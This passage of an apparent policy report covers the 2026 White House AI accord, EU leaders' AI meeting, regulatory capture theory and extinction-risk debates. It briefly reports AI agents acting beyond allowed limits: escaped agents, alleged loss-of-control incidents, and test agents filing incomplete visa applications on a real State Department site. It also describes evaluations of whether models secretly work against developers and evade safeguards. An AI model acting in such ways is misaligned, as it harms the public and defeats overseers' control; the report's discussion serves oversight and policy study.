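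OpenAI has since chosen four evaluators, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, citing its commitments under the accord among its reasons. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Apollo will study selected models, some of them unreleased, to test whether they could secretly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will run two assessments, on alignment and on monitoring, focused on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards). Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish its findings.

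The evaluators are to get source code, training data and intermediate versions of models where their work requires it, and they can talk to the engineers. This is far better access than Britain's AI Safety Institute reportedly had in its first months. OpenAI did not simply pick organisations that would flatter it, since METR had already investigated the Hugging Face breach, which made OpenAI look bad.

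Still, OpenAI decided whom to invite, what each would examine and which internal resources they would see. If it is unhappy with a report, it can give the next contract to someone else. Goodfire's work is closer to engineering help than to an audit. A regulator that assigned evaluators to companies could remove most of these doubts without changing the tests.

### "Morally binding"

Trump called the accord "almost like a constitution" and "morally binding", but nobody announced any means of enforcing it. Explaining why he trusted the companies to police themselves, he said that the models were very complex and that "it's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models". In 2023, Sunak had concluded from much the same fact that the government needed its own experts.

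The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) presents the White House's lighter approach in September as a change of direction from the June order, under which government officials were to scrutinise models before release. Both were voluntary, so the change was smaller than the contrast suggests. But under the September approach, evaluators hired by the companies examine the models instead of government officials.

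The executives described the accord as provisional. Zuckerberg said that "this is a start", and the text leaves open whether its measures will become law. Amodei repeated that AI had "very real risks" and said that ways to deal with them were still under discussion. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* also quotes Huang, who saw no conflict between innovation and safety. It includes criticism from Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, who said that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race would reduce the harm to Americans.

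At the Security Council, Amodei had asked for common testing standards and verification. Six days later he signed a one-page safety agreement that contained neither. He may have accepted what he could get from a president who had just rejected global regulation, and a small step that all the main American rivals joined could be worth more to him than a better text without them. The agreement also helped Trump, who could point to it while he continued to promote the industry's growth. The Straits Times put both parts of the meeting in its headline, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

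### What has happened since the signing

On 4 October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and gave it 120 days to recommend how the government should oversee AI. Trump said it would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure as well as the companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). That list is broader than the guest list for the second day at Bletchley Park, though the consultation is so far only a plan. Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that the task force adopted its charter in mid-October.

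Clayton has sounded tougher than the accord. In MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), he says that a company is responsible if its product hacks a website, and that the task force is considering mandatory incident reports. He cited a case in which Anthropic's agents, during tests between May and August, submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on the State Department's real website, though nobody was hurt. Clayton also wanted a candid dialogue with the companies that would keep the government informed without "holding people back". A duty to report would fit both aims, since it would inform officials without stopping research.

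Other officials have been using existing law. The Federal Trade Commission is investigating several leading AI companies and is expected to compel executives to testify. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also a vice-chair of Clayton's task force, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). California has sued OpenAI, and its attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control. Unlike a one-page accord, courts can impose penalties, but they usually act only after something has gone wrong.

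The accord itself got its first deadlines on 3 December, when the task force met the signatories again. SpaceX, which Musk also runs, was on the White House's list in place of xAI. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* sets out the dates:

| By | What the companies agreed |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team and hire the external auditor; announce a process for putting the controls in place |
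| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls; "aim to" have the board committee meet and review compliance |

These dates make it possible to catch a company that does nothing, which was not possible under the September text. The order is a little strange, because a company may hire its auditor a month before it has any minimum standards for the auditor to check. Those standards are also internal. The companies committed to having standards, but they only "aim" for a meeting of the board committee.

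At the same meeting, officials and companies repeated the government's assessment that AI companies' recent discoveries in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret, did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat". That assessment may well be correct, but the companies were helping the government reassure the public about their own discoveries, possibly before the auditors they had promised had started work.

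### Mensch and Hinton in Dublin

António Costa, who chairs the meetings of the EU's 27 national leaders, invited them to Dublin on 13 November for their first discussion devoted to AI. The meeting was informal, to allow open discussion, and nobody expected major decisions. Costa also invited two outsiders, according to InfoCom's *Η ΕΕ βάζει στο τραπέζι τη χρηματοδότηση ευρωπαϊκών μοντέλων AI* (2026). Arthur Mensch, who runs the French developer Mistral, joined the leaders' discussion of competitiveness, and Geoffrey Hinton joined the one on society.

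Mensch told the leaders that Europe had all the technology and talent it needed to lead in AI, but now needed speed, funding and close coordination between governments. People close to him relayed his remarks to the AFP news agency (Boursorama, 2026). Macron agreed in a post after the meeting, saying he wanted Europe to invest more, decide faster and give its companies "their first big contracts".

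Mistral would be an obvious candidate for such contracts. In their preparatory note, European Council officials had asked how public purchases could help the European AI market grow. The leaders were therefore taking advice on how much to spend from someone who hoped to receive some of the money. Any adviser who knew the European industry well would almost certainly have had a stake in it, but the leaders could also have heard from a customer or a competitor.

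There is a reasonable argument for helping Mistral. The same officials noted that Europe depends on foreign suppliers for computing power, advanced models, chips, cloud services and software. A government that relies on American companies for its models also relies on them for much of what it knows about the dangers, and it has little say if Washington decides not to regulate the industry. A strong developer in Europe would be subject to European law. But a government that has funded a national champion and runs its own services on that company's models may be reluctant to enforce the law when doing so would hurt the company.

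Safety was not a condition of Mistral's invitation to the Dublin meeting, and the reported results include no commitment from the company to publish a full safety framework, even though it had come last in the Future of Life Institute's index that July. The leaders will seldom be in a better position to ask for one than they were in Dublin, with the head of the company present and money from 27 governments to discuss.

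Hinton had left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks, and he has no AI company to promote. The discussion he joined covered fundamental rights (including children's), elections, cybersecurity, the concentration of market power, and international cooperation on the safety of advanced systems. Estonia and Finland wanted a common EU mechanism for responding to serious AI incidents, which the EU could have used the next time AI agents escaped. Estonia's prime minister, Kristen Michal, also insisted that Europe should not avoid new technology.

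Leaders gave more precise figures for money than for AI's dangers. The Brussels Times reports Ursula von der Leyen's estimate that "tech sovereignty" needs at least €500 billion in investment, with a financing proposal to follow. She said that 37 per cent of EU businesses used AI in 2025, and 66 per cent of those in Finland. She also said the EU was mobilising around €30 billion for seven gigafactories, but Stanciuc writes that a dispute between member states over the next EU budget is holding up the plan. So part of the leaders' problem was that they had not agreed to pay for what they had announced at the time of the Paris summit.

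Costa argued that the EU's experience with its AI Act, which regulates AI across the Union, would help it shape international standards through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. He called clear oversight a condition for public trust. The leaders will return to AI on 5 February 2027 at Alden Biesen, a castle in Belgium, and a social summit later that year will focus on AI's effects on society and work. By the February meeting, Clayton's 120 days will have just run out, and the six American companies should have hired their auditors and written their minimum standards. European leaders will therefore be able to see whether the companies have kept their morally binding promise before deciding what to ask of European companies.

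## How can consulting companies turn into capture?

Arthur Mensch may have given Europe's leaders good advice in Dublin even though his company stood to gain from it. Governments often listen to interested parties, such as farmers on food and doctors on hospitals, and most of this is ordinary influence. It becomes regulatory capture only if it moves policy away from the public interest. In practice the two are hard to tell apart, because a minister who follows a company's advice looks much the same whether the advice was sound or self-serving.

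### Stigler's market for regulation

The economist George Stigler (1971) analysed regulation as a good with supply and demand. A government can hand out money, forbid things and compel people, so every industry has a reason to want its help. For example, a firm might ask for a licence requirement because it keeps competitors out. Politicians can supply that help, and they need campaign money and, later, jobs.

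Consumers would usually pay for such a rule through higher prices. Stigler expected them to lose to the firms despite far outnumbering them. Suppose a rule costs 100 million customers one dollar a year each and passes the money to ten established firms (the figures are invented). Each firm gains $10 million a year, which pays for a lot of lobbying, but no customer will spend an afternoon fighting the rule to save a dollar. ProMarket (2021) traces this part of the theory to Mancur Olson, who had argued that small groups organise more easily than large ones.

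Stigler concluded that, as a rule, regulation is "designed and operated primarily for" the industry's benefit. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in his article, although people now associate him with it.

Many later scholars found Stigler's claims too sweeping. A critic writing in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among his article's five core weaknesses. Moss and Carpenter, who edited the book *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, concluded that capture varies in degree and kind, and that compelling evidence no longer supports the old picture of powerful firms inevitably buying their regulators. Stigler had described firms that wanted strict rules for their rivals, but researchers also began to study industries that want weak rules or none.

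Economists then modeled the legislature and the agency separately. In their models, the legislature writes the law, the agency applies it, and the firm knows things about itself that neither can see. The legislature relies on the agency to discover them. If the agency learns that a safety test would be cheap and keeps quiet, perhaps because its staff hope to work for the firm one day, the legislature never passes the rule it would have wanted.

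### What would prove capture?

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers. The paper adapts this definition from a review by the economist Ernesto Dal Bó and from other work. Under this definition, a good rule that companies persuade a government to adopt is not capture, and neither is a bad rule that officials write on their own, even if companies happen to profit from it.

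To show the first part, a critic has to say what the public interest is. The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed named 14 goals for AI regulation, including innovation, privacy, competitiveness and preventing harm. A rule that serves one goal can damage another, so people with different priorities may disagree about whether a law is the result of capture.

The second part requires evidence about causes. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) repeats Daniel Carpenter's warning that a rule can match one group's preferences without that group having captured anyone, because officials might have reached the same view independently. According to Wallach's review of *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, its editors complained that most people who allege capture make no rigorous effort to establish a cause. Their own definition requires regulation to go wrong "consistently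 or repeatedly", so one bad decision would not be enough.

Trump's order of June 2026 set a 30-day period for voluntary government review of new models, down from 90 days. To call this cut capture, someone would have to show that the longer review would have served the public better, for instance because testers need more than a month to find certain dangerous abilities, and that the companies caused the cut. Dated drafts, records of meetings and testimony from officials who had wanted to keep the 90 days would help show the companies' role. If officials had already decided on 30 days for their own reasons, the cut would not be capture, even though the companies wanted it.

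By this standard, the Bletchley Park guest list shows only that many companies had access, not what they did with it.

A government can also fail the public without being corrupt. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes this point and warns that other groups, including lawyers, media companies and the healthcare industry, have interests to defend against AI. If doctors persuaded a regulator to ban an AI system that diagnoses better than they do, the captured policy would harm both patients and the AI company.

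### What the interviews found

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with academics, current and former congressional staff, and people at think tanks and campaign groups, mostly in the United States. They did not approach anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose models at the time. The interviewer showed each expert a list of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

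| Channel | Interviews that named it, out of 17 | What companies do |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Shape which problems and remedies policymakers discuss |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobby officials at hearings, private meetings and dinners |
| Academic capture | 10 | Fund or promote researchers who may influence officials |
| Information management | 9 | Select, withhold or distort what officials learn |
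| Status | 7 | Benefit from officials' respect for technical experts and famous executives |
| Media capture | 7 | Influence journalists and news coverage |

These figures count interviews rather than people because one interview was with a group. Further down the list, experts named donations and gifts in four interviews, and mentioned companies that deliberately slow down official procedures in only one.

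Most interviewees worried that companies would get weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, although that is what most commentators on AI mean by "regulatory capture". One of the three said developers were not trying to protect a market through regulation because their products were not yet profitable. That may have been true in early 2024, but the argument is weaker now that OpenAI alone has tens of billions of dollars in yearly revenue to protect.

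The interviews cannot establish that capture has happened. Most of the experts did not think it had, and Wei and colleagues caution against that conclusion. Fifteen mentions show that agenda-setting was on the experts' minds, but a count of mentions doesn't measure how much any channel changed policy. The sample was small and not random, and it included no company lobbyists, who might have described some of the same dinners as education. The study also deliberately left out ways industry influence could benefit the public.

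*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) makes the stronger claim that the companies' control of narrative and regulation threatens the rule of law. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*, the researchers searched news articles about large international AI events and identified 27 established patterns of corporate capture. This is good evidence that AI companies use methods known from the tobacco, oil and pharmaceutical industries. But a news article can rarely show what a government would have done without the companies' involvement, and articles about summits are bound to feature executives and ministers together. Evidence of a method of influence therefore meets at most one part of the two-part test.

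### Who chooses the subject?

Agenda-setting begins before anyone drafts a rule, when someone proposes a category of technology to worry about. Officials then ask what is dangerous about that category, choose remedies for those dangers, and seek the expertise the remedies require. A company that helped define the category has therefore influenced every later step, even if it never asked for a favour.

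"Frontier AI" is a category of this kind. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed rules for it in July 2023, four months before the Bletchley Park summit. Eight of the paper's 24 authors listed an affiliation with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft or Cohere's research arm, and a ninth worked on it as an OpenAI contractor. The others came from universities, think tanks and a law firm. Three of the six lead authors were at OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

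Anderljung and colleagues defined frontier models as highly capable general-purpose models that could be dangerous enough to pose "severe risks to public safety". Their examples included helping a non-expert to make a biological weapon and evading human control through deception. They saw three difficulties for regulators:

- A model can turn out to have dangerous abilities that nobody expected.
- Once a company has released a model, it is hard to stop people from misusing it.
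- The abilities can spread quickly, for example if someone publishes or steals a model.

They therefore thought that self-regulation was unlikely to be enough, and proposed that governments set safety standards and make developers register and report on their work, so that officials can anticipate new developments. They also wanted governments to enforce the standards, possibly by requiring a licence to release a frontier model or even to develop one.

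The officials who planned the Bletchley Park summit chose the same category and built on definitions that companies and others already used, so people at frontier developers probably helped shape what governments discussed that autumn. But the developers' staff had help from academics and think tanks, and they wrote under their own names and affiliations.

It is harder to say that the paper served its authors' employers, because it proposed duties that would fall on those companies first. Sunak's government adopted the category but not the licence. A critic could say this suited the companies, since they got attention without a law. Another could say the licence would have suited them by keeping out competitors. These suspicions contradict each other, so anyone alleging capture has to choose between them by saying which outcome was worse for the public.

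Anderljung and colleagues excluded specialised models from the frontier category, even dangerous ones such as a system for designing toxic molecules, because they thought more targeted rules would suit them better. They also wrote that governments should deal urgently with the risks of current systems and that frontier regulation should be only one part of a broader policy, but governments could adopt their other proposals without following this advice.

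Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty (2025) argue in *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* that research on misuse and existential risk has overlooked jobs and wages, and they want broad participation in AI policy to prevent capture. *Brainrot* (2026), a paper on lost skills and addiction, links today's AI safety priorities to corporate-led initiatives and technical research. Both papers identify real gaps, but companies may not have created them, since safety researchers may have chosen their subjects because they found them more frightening or more interesting.

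Companies also influence which rules policymakers consider. According to people Wei and colleagues interviewed, firms regularly warn policymakers that regulation would make America lose an arms race with China, or ask them to regulate particular uses of AI instead of the models themselves. One interviewee said that voluntary policies such as Anthropic's safety framework "essentially set[] the agenda for regulation". Such frameworks later helped shape California's law. Wei and colleagues add that this isn't always harmful. A legislature that copies a good company policy makes it binding on careless companies as well.

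### What only the company knows

Officials often learn about a model from the company that built it. Suppose a developer runs ten safety tests and briefs a minister on only the eight with reassuring results. Everything the minister hears is true, but he still comes away thinking the model is safer than the full results suggest. He would need to know about the other two tests to notice the omission.

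The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed gave examples of AI companies withholding information. OpenAI published less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models, and several firms would not say what was in their training data. One expert described companies choosing which examples of responsible behaviour to share so that new rules seemed less necessary.

Technical knowledge also helps a company in an open argument. A former congressional staffer said that companies like to fight in the "technical weeds" and compared this to arguing with the military about the military's own statistics. A union that wants to discuss whether an employer should use a system at all may find the meeting is about error rates. But a rule that gets the error rates wrong may protect nobody, so officials can't refuse to discuss details.

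Dickinson (2026) concludes in *Law Proofing the Future* that legislatures should mostly leave new technologies alone. He argues that agencies lack the expertise to regulate them and turn to the industry for guidance, so companies like Google and Facebook end up shaping the rules meant to constrain them. He would rely instead on old, general law, such as fraud and contract law, which judges apply case by case and which no AI company wrote. This would give lobbyists fewer new rules to influence. But courts mostly act after someone has been harmed, which would be too late if the harm were a permanent loss of control over AI.

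Tran and colleagues tested one version of the information theory. American agencies generally have to invite and consider public comments on proposed rules, and companies could in principle use this procedure to overwhelm officials with technical material. The researchers collected 2,664 comments on 40 AI-related proposals and requests for information, and used language models to extract the sources each comment cited.

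Tran and colleagues found that businesses cited less evidence in their comments than any other group except private individuals. A business comment of typical length cited about four sources. Universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many in comments of the same length, and universities cited research articles at about eight times the business rate. The researchers found "little support" for the idea that comments alone are a means of information capture, and they noted that businesses that call for evidence-based policy supply rather little evidence.

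The result makes one suspicion about one procedure less likely. It is weaker evidence about private contacts, where companies can tell officials things they would never publish. The researchers also point to the industry's large advantages in lobbying, the media and congressional testimony. They left out reports that commenters had attached, which may have lowered the count for some businesses. Citing more also does not necessarily mean having more influence. Tran and colleagues refer to earlier studies of federal rules in which well-resourced commenters, particularly businesses, had disproportionate influence on the final text.

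### Paying for research

By funding research, companies can shape what officials read without changing anyone's findings. Studying large models takes computing power that most universities lack, so an academic may need a company's money or machines. The company supports projects that are useful to it, so officials who consult the literature find many papers on those subjects and few on others.

Companies can also choose which people to fund, instead of which projects. The former congressional staffer explained that companies may support researchers who already agree with them "rather than paying them to change their view". If ten economists support a rule and ten oppose it, and a company funds only the opponents, then after a few years the opponents will have more students, papers and invitations to testify, even if none of the 20 has changed their mind. Checking each paper for bias would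 miss the problem, because each paper may be honest.

Ties to industry are common even among its critics. One interviewee recalled asking a small group at an academic conference, all very critical of corporate influence, how many had ever been affiliated with DeepMind. A large percentage had. They still criticised the companies, so the money had evidently not bought their agreement, though the story is usually taken as a sign of how widely industry money has spread.

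Universities also promote their own work. In Tran and colleagues' study, universities cited their own research 462 times, and business commenters cited theirs 117 times. But 64 per cent of the business self-citations were to preprints, papers that had not yet passed peer review, compared with about 39 per cent for universities.

Wei and colleagues include auditors and standards bodies among the intermediaries that an industry can influence, because these groups do a regulator's work with private funding. The same is true of the evaluators that companies hired under the White House accord.

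### Changing jobs

Staff can move from government to industry or the other way, and the risks differ by direction. An official who hopes for a job in industry may treat a potential employer more leniently. After moving, the official knows which former colleagues to call and how they think.

Two of the experts independently brought up Cédric O, a former high-level French official known as a critic of the technology industry. He later co-founded Mistral and lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted the company from requirements. Another expert mentioned an aide to US Senator Chuck Schumer who went to work for Microsoft. When Schumer organised his first forum on AI, Microsoft was the only company with two representatives there. The hire may explain the extra seat, but nobody showed that this access changed a law.

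People who move into government, as Ian Hogarth did to run Britain's AI taskforce, bring knowledge that officials need, but they also bring the industry's views. In the United States, companies have also helped pay for technical staff in Congress. The former staffer told Wei and colleagues that offices with more technical expertise are somewhat less likely to choose the most extreme forms of regulation. The experts may be preventing foolish laws or weakening good ones. Comparing offices whose experts are funded independently with offices whose experts are funded by companies would help show which.

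The interviewees disagreed about how much this channel mattered in early 2024. Several expected it to grow once governments had passed rules, because companies would want to hire the people who wrote them. One compared AI to nuclear energy in the 1950s and saw few credible leaders on AI policy who had no industry ties and would not want an industry job later.

### Respect for the builders

Politicians usually can't judge the technical argument when two experts disagree about a model's dangers, so they may choose whom to believe based on who the experts are. Wei and colleagues take up James Kwak's idea of cultural capture, which he applied to financial regulation in 2013. According to this idea, policymakers more readily adopt the views of people in their own group, people they know socially, and people they consider higher in status than themselves.

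One interviewee said that politicians want to be close to "the cool tech CEO". Another described executives who dismiss outside experts as old and out of date, and who claim that only "the builders" understand AI and that builders aren't worried about it. Several prominent builders signed the 2023 extinction statement, so politicians should find it hard to believe that builders aren't worried. But the signers' status as builders also made the statement persuasive, so that status can support a warning as well as a reassurance.

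This channel is the hardest to prove or disprove, because it may leave no payment, contract or record of a meeting. Sunak's interview of Elon Musk on a stage in London showed how much standing Musk had with the prime minister, but not that Musk changed any policy. No interviewee thought that regulators identified with the AI industry in the way Kwak described for finance. And officials may have a good reason to respect engineers, who often know more than they do.

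### Who can afford the rule?

Stigler's established firm wants a strict rule because the rule will burden its competitors more. To see how this could work in AI, suppose every developer has to spend $10 million a year on tests, reports and lawyers. The figure is invented, and the important assumption is that the cost is the same for firms of every size.

| Yearly revenue | Burden if the rule covers everyone | Burden if firms below $500 million are exempt |
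|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| $500 million | 2% | 2% |
| $50 million | 20% | 0% |

If the rule covers every firm, the cost would be negligible for the largest, while the smallest would lose a fifth of its revenue and might give up. The large firm could sincerely support the rule for safety reasons and still gain from it.

In Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), the economist Sam Peltzman observes that large drug companies can handle the cost of proving a new medicine safe and effective far better than small innovators can. He also says that the costs of the Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010 led many smaller American banks to close. Neither example proves capture. A rule that protects patients can be worth having even if it also protects large firms.

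The exemption frees the smallest firm from the burden, so only the larger ones pay. The same $10 million of tests now slightly disadvantages incumbents instead of helping them. A company's support for "regulation" is therefore weak evidence of whom it wants to burden unless it also says where the threshold should be.

The exemption may encourage some firms to stay small, because a firm with $499 million in revenue pays nothing, while one with $500 million owes $10 million. Revenue is also a poor measure of danger. A new company with $50 million in sales and billions from investors could train a frontier model without any of the required tests. A threshold based on the computing power used in training would cover that company and exempt a larger one that only builds simple products.

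One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees doubted that such barriers matter at the frontier, since training a leading model can cost a billion dollars. Another $10 million would add one per cent, and anyone who can raise the billion can probably raise that too. A badly placed threshold is a greater risk to firms that adapt existing models or train modest ones, and these firms are also the least likely to have a chief executive at the meeting where leaders discuss the threshold.

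## Do warnings of extinction serve the companies that repeat them?

Strict rules can help an established company by burdening its competitors more, and a government that fears for human survival is more likely to accept them. Critics therefore distrust extinction warnings from frontier developers. They tend to make three complaints at once: the warnings are false, they distract from the harms AI already does, and they help incumbents by justifying licences or limits on open models. Each complaint needs its own evidence, because AI could be a real threat to humanity even if OpenAI profits from saying so, and a false warning would not keep out any competitor if governments ignored it.

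### Does a motive make a warning false?

Companies may have reasons to talk about doom that have nothing to do with how likely it is. Gulf News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* quotes Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the cybersecurity firm SentinelOne, who calls the arguments "sci-fi", though he sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council. He thinks they tempt developers because "it helps them recruit certain types of folks". An essayist in The Wire Science asks why "Dr Frankenstein is holding the pitchfork". One answer, he suggests, is that companies give up far less by pointing to a hypothetical threat than by dealing with the harm AI already does to society.

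Business Today's *Could AI really kill us all* relays MIT Technology Review's reply that companies do like to present AI as world-changing, but warning that their own products could be catastrophic is "hardly an obvious marketing strategy". That is probably right about customers, but some investors may take a warning of danger as a sign that the technology is powerful.

Proof that a company had a self-interested motive for warning of extinction would make its warning weaker evidence of the danger, but would not be a reason to think the danger smaller. Suppose, using invented figures, that a company would be 80 per cent likely to give the warning if the danger were real and 60 per cent likely if it were not, because the publicity helps it either way. Someone who had put the probability of the danger at 10 per cent should then raise it to about 13 per cent on hearing the warning.

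Warnings from people with less to gain deserve more weight. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton have no AI company to promote, and both signed the extinction statement. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and, according to the Associated Press, estimated a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction within a decade. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives", a claim unlikely to be marketing for either company.

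NDTV Profit (2026) reports that Alex Turner, a former safety researcher at Google DeepMind, puts the chance of extinction or a catastrophic derailment of civilisation even higher, at roughly one in three. He calls this an intuition based on his experience, not the result of a model. Turner left over a deal with the Pentagon that he believed broke the company's commitments, so his departure is stronger evidence of his distrust of its promises than of his fear of extinction.

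People who quit their jobs to warn about AI deserve a hearing, but they are not a random sample of AI company employees. The big developers employ thousands of people, and the most frightened are the most likely to resign and talk to reporters. Former employees may also have absorbed their old colleagues' assumptions along with their knowledge.

Sceptics can have interests too. Yann LeCun, who considers AI doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust, was for years the chief AI scientist at Meta. The company let anyone download its Llama models and stood to lose from limits on open models. But working for an AI company doesn't make either LeCun or Sam Altman wrong.

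Arguments about the danger itself are more useful. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience at New York University, thought Dario Amodei exaggerated when he warned that AI agents might soon threaten the whole internet. Newsbeast, a Greek news site summarising a Guardian article, reports that Marcus cited a British government evaluation in which one of Anthropic's advanced models could break into only small, poorly protected systems on its own. Alan Woodward of the University of Surrey added that the internet isn't a single system and that traffic can go around a problem. Amodei was warning about what might be possible in six to twelve months, so a test of an existing model cannot refute him. However, the damage he described, hundreds of billions of dollars, would be catastrophic but not existential.

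The path from today's systems to extinction is harder to describe. Researchers at RAND concluded in 2025 that AI could not at present cause the use of nuclear weapons, because command systems have strict safeguards. They thought this could change if militaries involved AI models in decisions about using them. They also described how AI might help create a new pathogen, but in their scenario people planned and carried out the attack. Coxon himself admits it is "very difficult to convey specific scenarios".

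Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry's power, objects more broadly that nobody can currently verify or refute these scenarios scientifically. She also argues that percentages attached to them have little scientific value. This is a good reason not to treat "10 per cent" as a measurement, but it applies equally to claims that the chance is close to zero, so it cannot show that the warnings are false. The International AI Safety Report calls the likelihood, nature and timing of loss of control "unusually ambiguous", which still seems the fairest description.

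### Do extinction headlines distract the public?

In 2023 the editors of the journal Nature urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to their editorial, cites a Washington Post article in which critics accused believers in AI doom of obsessing over one kind of catastrophe and excluding many others. If this complaint is right, hearing about extinction should make people worry less about biased algorithms or lost jobs.

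Hoes and Gilardi tested that prediction in three online experiments with 10,800 people (*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, 2025). They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody could take part twice.

The researchers divided participants into four groups. One read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity, another read about present harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing different outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

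| Rating | Study | Scale | Effect of extinction headlines | Clear after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Yes |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | Yes |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | No |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | No |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | No |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | No |
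| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | No |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | Borderline |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | No |

The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests at the usual 5 per cent threshold, chance alone would produce three or four apparent effects.

If extinction headlines distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. They fell in one of the seven comparisons, when participants in the second study rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower. The corrected probability of a difference that large arising by chance was 5.1 per cent, just over the 5 per cent threshold. The drop did not reappear in the larger third study, which asked each person to rate every statement instead of one from each set. It was probably due to chance, though a small effect remains possible.

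People in the third study also thought that AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely. Hoes told the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems".

The evidence supports little more than the claim that warnings of extinction do not automatically serve the companies that repeat them. Participants read five headlines in one sitting, which cannot reproduce the effect of years of news coverage. They could also rate every danger highly, because the questionnaire did not make them trade one worry off against another.

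Extinction warnings don't seem to rouse many people, which is a problem for campaigners. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that communication built around existential risk has failed to produce sustained public mobilisation, because people avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate exponential growth and cannot relate the scenario to their own lives. Concern rises more when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. If so, the warnings don't distract the public much, but they would also be a poor way for companies to frighten voters into demanding a licensing law.

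### Officials have less room than the public

Voters can worry about bias and extinction at the same time, but a minister has a limited number of staff, bills and days at a summit. The survey results therefore do not settle whether the warnings crowd out other subjects in government. At Bletchley Park, officials did leave discrimination and automation outside the summit's scope.

*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that Britain's House of Lords called apocalyptic concerns exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate dangers such as cyber-attacks, terrorist content and disinformation. A Lords committee still accepted that catastrophe could not be ruled out. The paper itself objects that wealthy countries choose which danger comes first. Kenya has already been through wars of misinformation, and Kenyans may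 have more to lose from another than from a hypothetical superintelligence.

These criticisms show that people in politics feared warnings of extinction would distract from present harms. To show that this happened, a critic would need to find a law or an investigation into present harms that officials dropped because of the warnings. Comparing governments that took up extinction risk in 2023 with governments that did not would also help. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers both hiring software and the most capable general-purpose models, so at least one legislature addressed both.

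A US Senate hearing on 16 May 2023 is one small example of how politicians react to warnings of extinction. On the whole, the threat to humanity did not stop senators from discussing present harms. *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023), a rush transcript of the hearing, shows that the chairman, Richard Blumenthal, read out Altman's old remark that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Blumenthal then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs, which Blumenthal called his own biggest nightmare. Other senators asked about elections, local news, personal data, languages other than English and children. John Kennedy, however, asked the witnesses to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might use the technology to kill everyone.

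### Altman asks for a licence

Kennedy asked the witnesses what rules they would make if they were king or queen for a day. Altman said he would create an agency that could grant and revoke licences for "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities". He would also set safety standards and require models to pass tests before release, such as one for whether a model could copy itself and escape onto the internet. Independent auditors would check whether models complied.

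This is the critics' main example, because the head of the best-known AI company was asking the state to decide who could build products like its own. Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Creator Wants an AI Regulatory Agency and That’ll Totally Work* (2023) described it as part of a familiar "playbook", in which technology executives have stopped opposing regulation outright and instead campaign for the kind they prefer.

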